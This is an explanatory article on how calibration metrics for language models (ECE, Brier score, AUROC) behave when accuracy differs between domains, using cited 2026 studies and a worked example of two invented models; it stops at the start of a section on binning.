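# Comparing Language Model Calibration Across Domains With Different Accuracy

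## What is compared when a model's confidence is tested in several domains

A large language model can give each of its answers a confidence, which is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely these estimates match how often the answers are right. For example, if a model gives 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, it is well calibrated at that level if about 800 are right and overconfident if only 600 are. Software built on these models uses the confidence to decide when to accept an answer, search for more information or pass the question to a person, so poor calibration can lead to bad decisions even when most answers are right.

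A model's accuracy often differs widely between subjects, and the usual measures of calibration depend on accuracy as well as confidence. This makes it hard to tell whether a model is as well calibrated in law as in medicine, or which of two models has confidence that better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Developers publish little that would help. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families and found no calibration scores. Most comparisons come from outside groups, who choose their own questions, prompts and metrics.

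### From a question to a score

A domain is a set of questions of one subject or kind, such as medicine, trivia or graduate physics. A researcher puts each question to the model, and a grader compares the model's answer with a reference answer and assigns a correctness label z, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The grader may be a person, a string-matching rule or another language model. The researcher pairs each label with the model's confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. After a few hundred questions, the researcher has a list of pairs (c, z) and uses a metric to reduce it to one number.

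*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines a prediction as an answer, a confidence and an outcome. The standard formulas use only the confidence and the outcome, so they can't distinguish a grading error from a mistake by the model. In one example from the paper, the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model writes "the FBI". A strict string match marks this correct answer as wrong (z = 0).

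*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each model received three prompts per question. The first asked for the probability that it would solve the problem and told it not to try yet. The second asked for a solution. The third showed the model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. Each answer therefore has two confidence estimates, and their quality can differ greatly. On mathematics, Claude's advance estimates did no better than chance at separating the problems it would solve from those it would not, while its later estimates separated them well.

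### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers take the number c from four main sources.

- **A stated number.** The prompt simply asks for it. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals are closed.
- **Token probability.** A model writes in tokens, short pieces of text, and computes a probability for every token it might write next. The probability it gave to the answer it wrote can serve as its confidence.
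- **P(True).** Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of "True".
- **Agreement among repeated samples.** The researcher asks the same question many times, say twenty, and counts how large a share of the samples give the same answer.

Confidence can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure can decide the result. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Llama 3.1 70B on factual questions with a single right answer, and it got 48% of them right. Its stated confidence averaged 94.8%, a score from token probabilities 77.6%, P(True) 79.2%, and agreement among samples 51.3%. On average, the model was therefore overconfident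 by about 47 percentage points when measured by stated confidence, but by only about 3 points when measured by agreement among samples.

The sources of confidence also differ in which questions they score higher, not just in their overall level. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token-based confidence in 30 models and found an average correlation across questions of only 0.135. Even the token probability of a fixed answer depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares stated and token confidence on identical answers and counts the settings in which changing the lead-in text changes which of the two scores better.

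Agreement among samples can understate confidence when a question has several correct answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for any over-the-counter headache drug. Eighteen of twenty samples are right, but six name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen, so acetaminophen gets a confidence of 0.3. A domain with many such questions will look underconfident for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows. Comparisons across domains have to use the same confidence source and prompt, and even then the source may suit one domain better than another.

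### Calibration, discrimination and three metrics

A model's confidence scores can be good in two separate ways. They are well calibrated if they match the model's accuracy, so that answers given 0.7 confidence are right 70% of the time. They discriminate well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores' overall level. A model that gives every answer 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong. If a calibrated model ranks every right answer above every wrong one, halving all its scores would ruin its calibration without changing the ranking.

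Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, called bins, with similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. The best possible ECE is zero. Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Researchers measure this with the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy and is negative when the model is underconfident.

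The Brier score has its roots in weather forecasting; Glenn Brier published it in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness label:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. An answer given with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is useful for judging overall performance but makes it harder to work out what went wrong.

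AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

The symbols c⁺ and c⁻ stand for the model's confidence in a right answer and in a wrong answer. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Only the order of the confidences matters, so adding 0.1 to all of them does not change the value.

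How far the metrics can come apart is easy to show in a simulation. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, generated answers of which half were right on average and gave every one of them a confidence of 0.5. The ECE was 0.00, as good as it gets, and the AUROC was 0.50, as uninformative as it gets. Real scores show a milder version of this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement among samples and 0.037 for a signal read from the model's internals, a difference too small to tell from noise. Yet accuracy varied far more between high and low confidence under agreement than under stated confidence: on the standard measure of that spread, agreement scored more than twice as high. (The three ECEs come from somewhat different sets of questions,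 so the near-tie is rougher than the decimals suggest.)

### Why accuracy differs between domains

A model's base accuracy in a domain, written a, is the share of the domain's questions that it answers correctly. Base accuracy varies partly because a model's knowledge differs between domains. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a range of models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and even within one country's legal system, average accuracy ranged from 0.81 in labour law to 0.71 in procedural and administrative law.

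Difficulty can also vary within a single subject. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) varies difficulty alone, using a test that gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower margin makes the task harder. Official life tables supply the true chance. The models lowered their confidence when the task was harder, but not nearly enough. With a one-year margin, their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right, and the models gave 34.2% on average.

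The format of the questions matters too. With K answer options, blind guessing is right 1/K of the time, and this guessing floor differs between question sets. Michael and colleagues used true/false questions (a floor of 0.5), science questions with four options (0.25) and law-school logic problems with five (0.2). An accuracy of 0.6 is barely better than a coin in the true/false set and respectable in the five-option one. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

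$$a_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

Correcting for guessing changes an accuracy of 0.6 to 0.2 with two options and to 0.5 with five. This makes accuracies easier to compare, but it doesn't help with calibration, because the model's confidence is still an estimate of its uncorrected accuracy.

The floor also lets a model that knows nothing get a decent score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes some four-option questions that are unknowable by design, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A human tester who got 92% of the benchmark's spatial puzzles right got 28% of these right. A model that guesses at random and gives 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated in expectation and earns a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models tested did worse than that over the whole benchmark.

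### Three comparisons that are easy to mix up

When two models answer the same questions in one domain, a difference in accuracy alone can determine which one scores better. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which both models attach confidence 1.0 to every answer. The more accurate model then gets the better ECE and Brier score, although both express confidence in exactly the same way.

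When one model is tested in two domains, the model stays fixed while the questions, the guessing floor and possibly the grader all change at once. Michael and colleagues found that their eleven models were overconfident on the law-school logic problems, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. But Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between corrected accuracy and ECE across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, though they measured confidence by token probabilities on lettered options rather than by numbers the models stated.

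Lower accuracy in a domain does not always mean worse discrimination either. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) sorted questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU into six groups of subjects and tested 33 models. Applied and professional subjects had the lowest average accuracy, 0.828, but the highest average AUROC, 0.750. The humanities had the highest accuracy, 0.922, but an AUROC of 0.688.

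A comparison can also test whether the ranking of several models holds from one domain to the next. For accuracy in Colombian law, it largely does. It did not hold in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which used an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and leaves abstentions neutral. Models from three different companies took first place across its six domains. In Kale's data, the calibration ranking also changed. Based on the confidence given after answering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower ECE than GPT-5.4 on trivia (0.077 against 0.194) and mathematics (0.108 against 0.315), but a higher one on logic (0.472 against 0.286). Their AUROCs on logic were practically equal (0.695 and 0.690), so Claude's problem there was the overall level of its confidence and hardly its ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

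How a model's calibration varies across domains does not determine how it ranks against other models, or vice versa. A model can be much worse calibrated in law than in trivia and still be the best calibrated model in both. It can also have the same ECE in every domain but rank first in only some of them, because another model has a lower ECE in the others.

### Two invented models

An example with made-up numbers shows all three comparisons. Models A and B each answer 100 questions in a familiar domain and 100 in an unfamiliar one. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.85, while Model B gives each answer either 0.9 or 0.5.

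| Model | Confidence | Right answers, familiar domain | Right answers, unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 85 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| B | 0.9 | 67 of 70 | 24 of 40 |
| B | 0.5 | 13 of 30 | 16 of 60 |

With one bin for each confidence value, the metrics come out as follows.

| Domain | Model | Base accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
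| Familiar | A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.50 |
| Familiar | B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.106 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar | A | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.2325 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar | B | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.282 | 0.67 |

Model A has the better ECE in both domains, and Model B has the better AUROC in both. Model B has the better Brier score in the familiar domain, but Model A has the better one in the unfamiliar domain. A researcher who correctly calculated and reported only one of these metrics could therefore conclude that A is better, that B is better, or that it depends on the domain.

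On the unfamiliar questions, Model B uses its low confidence value 60 times instead of 30, which lowers its mean confidence from 0.78 to 0.66. Model A's confidence doesn't change. But B's accuracy halves, from 0.80 to 0.40, while A's falls only from 0.85 to 0.70, so A ends up with the smaller calibration error.

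## Expected calibration error and how it moves with accuracy

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q. All its answers fall into one bin, with mean confidence q and accuracy a, so the sum in the ECE formula has a single term:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a - q|$$

Model A in the invented example works this way with q = 0.85, which is why its ECE was 0 at 85% accuracy and 0.15 at 70%. At 95% accuracy, its ECE would be 0.10. A plot of ECE against accuracy is a V with its lowest point at a = q. The model is overconfident when a is below q, where each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers its ECE by 0.01, and underconfident when a is above q, where each extra point raises it by 0.01. Language models tend to state high confidence, so on hard questions their accuracy is usually below q, and the more accurate model has the lower ECE.

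### When confidence varies from answer to answer

The same thing happens with many confidence values, as long as the model is overconfident in every bin that contains answers. All the gaps then have the same sign, and the absolute value bars can go:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b) = \bar{c} - a$$

The weighted average of the bins' mean confidences is the overall mean confidence, c̄, and the weighted average of their accuracies is the overall accuracy, a. If no bin is underconfident, ECE equals the overconfidence gap, c̄ − a. ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and it is larger when some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, because their errors add up in ECE but offset each other in the gap.

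In the unfamiliar domain, Model B is overconfident at both of its confidence values, so its ECE of 0.26 equals its mean confidence (0.66) minus its accuracy (0.40). In the familiar domain, it is underconfident at 0.9 and overconfident at 0.5. These errors partly cancel when accuracy is subtracted from mean confidence, so the difference is only −0.02, but the ECE is 0.06.

On LifeEval, the life-expectancy test of Michael and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had a mean confidence of 72.0% and an accuracy of 53.5%, and its ECE of 0.185 equaled the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean confidence was within half a point of its accuracy, but its ECE was still 0.025 because it was overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

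Yang and colleagues use this result to isolate the effect of accuracy. Let μ₁ be a model's mean confidence on its right answers and μ₀ its mean confidence on its wrong ones. Its overall mean confidence is aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀. If every bin is overconfident, ECE is this average minus a, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,\bigl[1 - (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\bigr]$$

Now take two models, one weaker and one stronger, that spread their confidence over right answers in the same way and over wrong answers in the same way. They share μ₁ and μ₀ and differ only in how often they are right:

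$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{weak}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{strong}} = (a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}})\,\bigl[1 - (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\bigr]$$

The last factor cannot be negative, so the stronger model never has the worse ECE under these conditions. The factor also determines how much ECE changes with accuracy. It is 1 when a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, as Model A is, and it shrinks as the two means move apart. It reaches 0 for a model with confidence 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one.

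In the familiar domain, Model B assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 67 of its 80 right answers and 3 of its 20 wrong ones, and 0.5 to the rest. If it assigned 0.9 to the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers at every level of accuracy, its ECE would change as follows.

| Base accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.670 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
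| 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.80 | 0.780 | −0.020 | 0.060 |
| 0.90 | 0.808 | −0.093 | 0.093 |

For an accuracy of 0.40, which is Model B's accuracy in the unfamiliar domain, the calculation gives an ECE of 0.27. The model's actual ECE there is 0.26. Its confidence also got much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67), but the fall in accuracy alone would have been enough to raise the ECE that far.

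Yang and colleagues describe the assumption of identical confidence on right and on wrong answers as an illustrative limit, and don't claim that real models differ only in accuracy. To see whether the pattern appears in practice, they tested eight pairs of open models or settings, such as a large and a small version of Llama 3.1, on five benchmarks. Across the 40 comparisons, differences in accuracy and differences in ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). The more accurate model usually had the lower ECE, and the gap in ECE tended to be larger when the gap in accuracy was larger. The algebra predicts this pattern, but the correlation can't show that the algebra explains it, because the same pattern would appear if stronger models were better at judging their own answers.

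### How to score zero without knowing anything

A model can get a perfect ECE by assigning every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, or base rate, as Model A does in the familiar domain. In the unfamiliar domain, it would only have to assign every answer 0.70 to get a perfect ECE.

The model's accuracy over all 200 questions is 0.775. If it gave every answer that confidence regardless of domain, its ECE on the combined set would be zero, even though it would be underconfident by 7.5 points in the familiar domain and overconfident by 7.5 points in the unfamiliar one. A single ECE for a mixed benchmark can therefore hide errors that a separate ECE for each domain would show.

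*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with four hypothetical confidence estimators that judge the same answers, half of which are right.

- The oracle gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one.
- The softened oracle gives 0.75 to right answers and 0.25 to wrong ones.
- The base-rate estimator gives 0.5 to everything.
- The noisy base-rate estimator draws a random number between 0.25 and 0.75 for each answer, whether it is right or wrong.

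To measure how useful each would be, they imagine a user who trusts an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, which is higher for riskier tasks. Each right answer the user trusts earns 1 − t, and each wrong answer the user rejects earns t. Dividing the total by what the oracle would earn and averaging over all thresholds gives a utility score with a maximum of 1. The table follows from these definitions, assuming many answers and narrow bins.

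| Estimator | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC | Utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Softened oracle | 0.25 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Base rate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Noisy base rate | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

The softened oracle has the highest ECE of the four estimators, worse even than the one that produces random numbers. But a threshold of 0.5 on its scores separates every right answer from every wrong one, and mapping 0.75 to 1 and 0.25 to 0 would turn it into an oracle. No remapping can do this for the base-rate estimator, because it gives right and wrong answers the same number.

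The ECE of the softened oracle also stays at 0.25 on every task. Subramani and colleagues compare a summary for a course project, where a user might accept any answer with confidence above 0.5, with a trading agent, where the user might demand 0.9. The softened oracle works perfectly for the summary, but its confidence never reaches 0.9, so the trading agent's user rejects every answer, including the correct ones.

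Their tests on real models show a milder form of the same conflict. On a tool-calling benchmark, averaged over six models, two baseline methods had a calibration error of 0.02 (on a smoothed version of ECE) and a utility of 0.78. An estimator trained on activity in the models' late layers had a worse calibration error (0.07) but a better utility (0.87).

### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

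If a model's confidence varies less than its accuracy, the model will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have documented this hard-easy effect in people since the 1970s. Testing for it in language models is awkward because a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model, and difficulty ratings from another model reflect that model's errors.

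Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six question sets and found a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The sets differ in much besides difficulty, so the team built LifeEval, which varies only the difficulty of a single task.

In LifeEval, where a model guesses a person's age at death to within r years, the true chance of success comes from US life tables. These give d_i, the chance that someone of the person's sex who has reached age i dies at that age. If the person has already reached age s and the model guesses age k, the true chance is

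$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,d_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=s}^{i-1}(1-d_j)$$

S_i is the chance of surviving from age s to age i. Multiplying it by d_i gives the chance of dying at age i, and the sum adds these chances over the ages that would make the guess right. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the best possible guess's chance of being right, so it doesn't depend on any model's output.

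The models were overconfident at the hardest setting, a margin of one year, where they gave 34.2% and their true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years they were underconfident, giving 80.5% when their true chance was 92.0%.

For each model, Michael and colleagues also measured, as a slope, how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means overconfidence is the same at every difficulty level. If the guesses are close to the best possible, a slope near 1 means confidence hardly responds to difficulty. The table gives averages for the two groups and a selection of the models, most of them from 2024 and 2025.

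| Model or group | True chance of success | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models, average | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Six chat models, average | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chat) | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
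| GPT-4o (chat) | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

Accuracy can't explain the difference in ECE between the reasoning and chat models, because accuracy can't vary much among models on this task. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time, and every model but the smallest came within four points of that. The chat models' ECE was four times as high as the reasoning models', almost entirely because of the confidence they stated. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of success averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Reasoning may not be the whole cause, as the reasoning models also tend to be larger.

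GPT-4o has a slightly better ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its overconfidence grows three times as fast with question difficulty. ECE alone doesn't show this difference, which matters a lot to anyone who plans to move from easy questions to hard ones.

Ordinary exam questions show a similar pattern. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested three older models on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. These are the chemistry results when the prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence. The last column adds ECE to accuracy. Since ECE can't be smaller than mean confidence minus accuracy, this sum is the maximum possible mean confidence, and it equals mean confidence if every bin was overconfident.

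| Model | Level | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | High school | 67.0% | 20.7 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | College | 56.0% | 29.9 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Expert | 30.6% | 50.7 | 81.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | High school | 59.5% | 30.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | College | 54.0% | 35.9 | 89.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Expert | 32.2% | 51.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | High school | 79.0% | 12.5 | 91.5 |
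| GPT-4o | College | 59.0% | 31.1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | Expert | 35.0% | 48.5 | 83.5 |

From high school to expert level, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 44 points, while the sum of its accuracy and ECE fell by only 8. ECE rose almost as much as accuracy fell, much as it would for a model with one fixed confidence. The levels are only a rough guide to what is hard for a model. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, scored higher on college physics (52.0%) than on high-school physics (48.7%).

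Xu and colleagues also tested asking for confidence separately, by giving the model ten questions and having it estimate how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. This generally lowered its confidence. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE dropped from 48.5 to 16.1 with little change in accuracy. But Llama 3 70B's ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 on college biology, where it gets 90% right. Each estimate now covered ten questions, so the before and after figures are not strictly comparable. In terms of the V, the new prompt reduces q, which helps where accuracy is far below q and can hurt where the two were already close.

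*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve models did 38 tasks in eight domains, with a standard and a hard subset, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10 after each answer. On the standard tasks, larger models had smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy. On the hard tasks, where the six main models got 27% to 52% right, the gap stayed large even for the largest models.

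A rating of 8 out of 10 isn't necessarily a claim to be right 80% of the time, so the size of these gaps depends on how one converts ratings into probabilities. The contrast between the two subsets is more reliable because the conversion was the same for both. This contrast might mean that larger models judge themselves better on familiar kinds of task, or that their confidence was always high and their accuracy on the standard tasks has risen to match it. On both subsets, the model's rating of the effort a task took was a closer guide to accuracy than its confidence was.

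### Is the hard-easy effect an artefact?

The simplest explanation, and the one Michael and colleagues favour, is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy sign of accuracy, and a change in difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. Suppose that mean confidence follows the true chance of success p only part of the way:

$$\bar{c} = m + k\,(p - m)$$

Here m is the level at which confidence and the true chance p agree, and k, between 0 and 1, is how much confidence changes per unit change in p. The overconfidence gap is (1 − k)(m − p). For any k below 1, it is positive on questions with p below m and negative on questions with p above m, which is the hard-easy effect. A line through LifeEval's figures for the one-year and 20-year margins gives k ≈ 0.56 and m ≈ 0.66, so the models' confidence fell by 5 to 6 points when the true chance fell by 10. The base-rate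 estimator is the extreme case, with k = 0.

The effect can be an artefact, depending on what keeps k below 1. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher calls the questions it got wrong "hard" and the ones it got right "easy", the model will seem overconfident by 70 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 30 on the easy ones. A weaker version of this happens whenever researchers use the same answers to estimate both difficulty and overconfidence. LifeEval avoids this problem because life tables fix the difficulty and the true chance in advance.

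Random noise in the stated number is another possible explanation, but noise that is as often too high as too low averages out over many questions, except near the ends of the scale. A model can't state less than 0%, so if the true chance is 9.6%, its errors will more often be upward. This may explain some of the excess in the one-year setting, although the errors would have to be very large to raise the average to 34.2%.

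Confidence may also vary less than accuracy because the model can't judge how hard a question is. If so, keeping confidence near its usual level is sensible. Xu and colleagues recount that the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy explained human misjudgments this way in 2008, arguing that people have imperfect information about their own performance, so their estimates lean toward the middle. A model with similarly imperfect information could be well calibrated over a benchmark of mixed difficulty and still show a hard-easy effect when researchers split the questions by difficulty.

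That defence is reasonable for many benchmarks but weak for LifeEval, because the prompt states the age and the margin, which determine the difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's slope of 0.053 shows that a model can use this information. For Claude Haiku 3 and most of the other chat models, the effect looks like a real failure to track difficulty. LifeEval covers only one kind of question. The models may also have seen the life tables in training, but that should have made the task easier.

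*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) offers some evidence of the same failure within a single academic subject. In this field experiment, models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each task. Their ratings identified the hardest tasks, but among the rest they barely tracked how often the models succeeded. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on the problems the models had rated easy.

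### A benchmark built from hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, mostly academic, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its leaderboard gives a calibration error next to each accuracy. The error is a relative of ECE that squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root, so large gaps count for more:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b)^2}$$

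With the same bins, it is never lower than ECE. For a model with a single confidence value, it is again |a − q|, so a model that was always 100% sure would have an error of 100% minus its accuracy.

The accuracies and errors in the table are from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard as of November 2026. The model names are from Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* index, which reproduces those accuracies. The newest model in the table dates from the first half of 2026.

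| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 55.7 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 42 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 63.8 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error is close to what it would be if it had reported 100% confidence in every answer. Another model on the leaderboard has almost the same accuracy, 46.5%, but an error of only 20. Both models answered the same questions, so the difference must come from their confidence. The older o3 has less than half their accuracy but a lower error than most of the models above it.

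Changes in calibration error over time are harder to interpret because accuracy changes too. In August 2025 the top model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. By November 2026 the leader had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. This 11-point drop does not by itself show better calibration, because a model that was always certain would have improved by more than 29 points over the same rise in accuracy, from 74.7 to 45.2, without expressing its confidence any differently.

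The organisers' choice of questions also raises the calibration errors. They considered an exact-match question only if several leading models had got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. For those models, this is close to the artefact described above, in which a researcher labels questions "hard" because a model missed them and then finds the model overconfident on them. Even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident on a test made up of questions it got wrong. The effect should be weaker for later models, which make different mistakes, though they may share some weaknesses with the earlier ones.

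### Is accuracy a confounder?

Yang and colleagues call accuracy a confounder, an outside factor that distorts a comparison. They argue that if two models assign confidence to their right answers in the same way, and to their wrong answers in the same way, neither has better confidence than the other, and a metric that scores one higher is measuring something else. People often report that larger models, or models that reason before answering, have confidence that better indicates when they are right. Raw ECE can't support that claim, because answering more questions correctly usually lowers ECE too. When Yang and colleagues compared models at matched accuracy, the ranking often changed.

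One argument for letting calibration error rise when accuracy falls and confidence doesn't is that a user who sees a confidence of 0.9 wants to know whether such answers are right nine times in ten. Suppose two models are certain of everything, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. A user of the weaker model gets false assurance four times as often. A metric that scored the models equally because they behave the same way would hide what the user most needs to know. Michael and colleagues argue similarly that if a model stays just as confident where it performs worse, people must either watch it constantly or stop using it. Scale Labs' leaderboard page gives the same standard as a rule of thumb, that 50% accuracy should go with about 50% confidence.

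The dispute turns on what it means for two models to have the same confidence behaviour. Bayes' rule connects the two possible meanings:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid c)}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid c)} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{\Pr(c\mid \text{right})}{\Pr(c\mid \text{wrong})}$$

Yang and colleagues hold the last fraction fixed, which is how often a model uses confidence c on right answers relative to wrong ones. A user cares about the left-hand side, the odds that an answer with confidence c is right. If accuracy changes, they can't both stay the same. If Model B keeps its habits from the familiar domain, an answer with confidence 0.5 is right 43% of the time when overall accuracy is 0.80, but only 11% of the time when accuracy is 0.40. To stay calibrated in the harder domain, the model would have to lower its confidence on right answers as well as wrong ones. Yang and colleagues treat a model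 that doesn't do this as behaving the same way in both domains, while for the user it has failed to adjust.

This makes "confounder" a slightly awkward word for correctness. In a medical trial, age can be a confounder because it affects recovery without being part of the definition of recovery. Correctness is part of the definition of calibration, so adjusting for it changes the quantity being studied. The adjusted comparison is still useful because it estimates how two models would compare if they were right equally often. Yang and colleagues still consider ECE informative, and they recommend using their adjusted scores alongside the raw ones.

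The raw gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy in a domain is the right guide to how far to trust its confidence there, but it doesn't reliably indicate why the model goes wrong. If a model is overconfident by 5 points in trivia and by 30 in graduate physics, a physicist should discount its confidence heavily, whatever the cause. But the larger gap doesn't show that the model is worse at recognising its own mistakes in physics, because it may just make more of them.

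## How binning and sample size distort calibration error

The examples so far gave each confidence value its own bin and treated each bin's accuracy as exact. In a real test, a researcher often has to group different confidence values and estimate each group's accuracy from a few dozen answers. Grouping can hide calibration errors, and small samples can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Both effects vary in size across domains, so either can change which domain or model gets the better score.

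Before sorting answers into bins, the researcher has to choose the bin edges, for example 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Researchers have no agreed rule for where to put the edges or how many bins to use. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, note that researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

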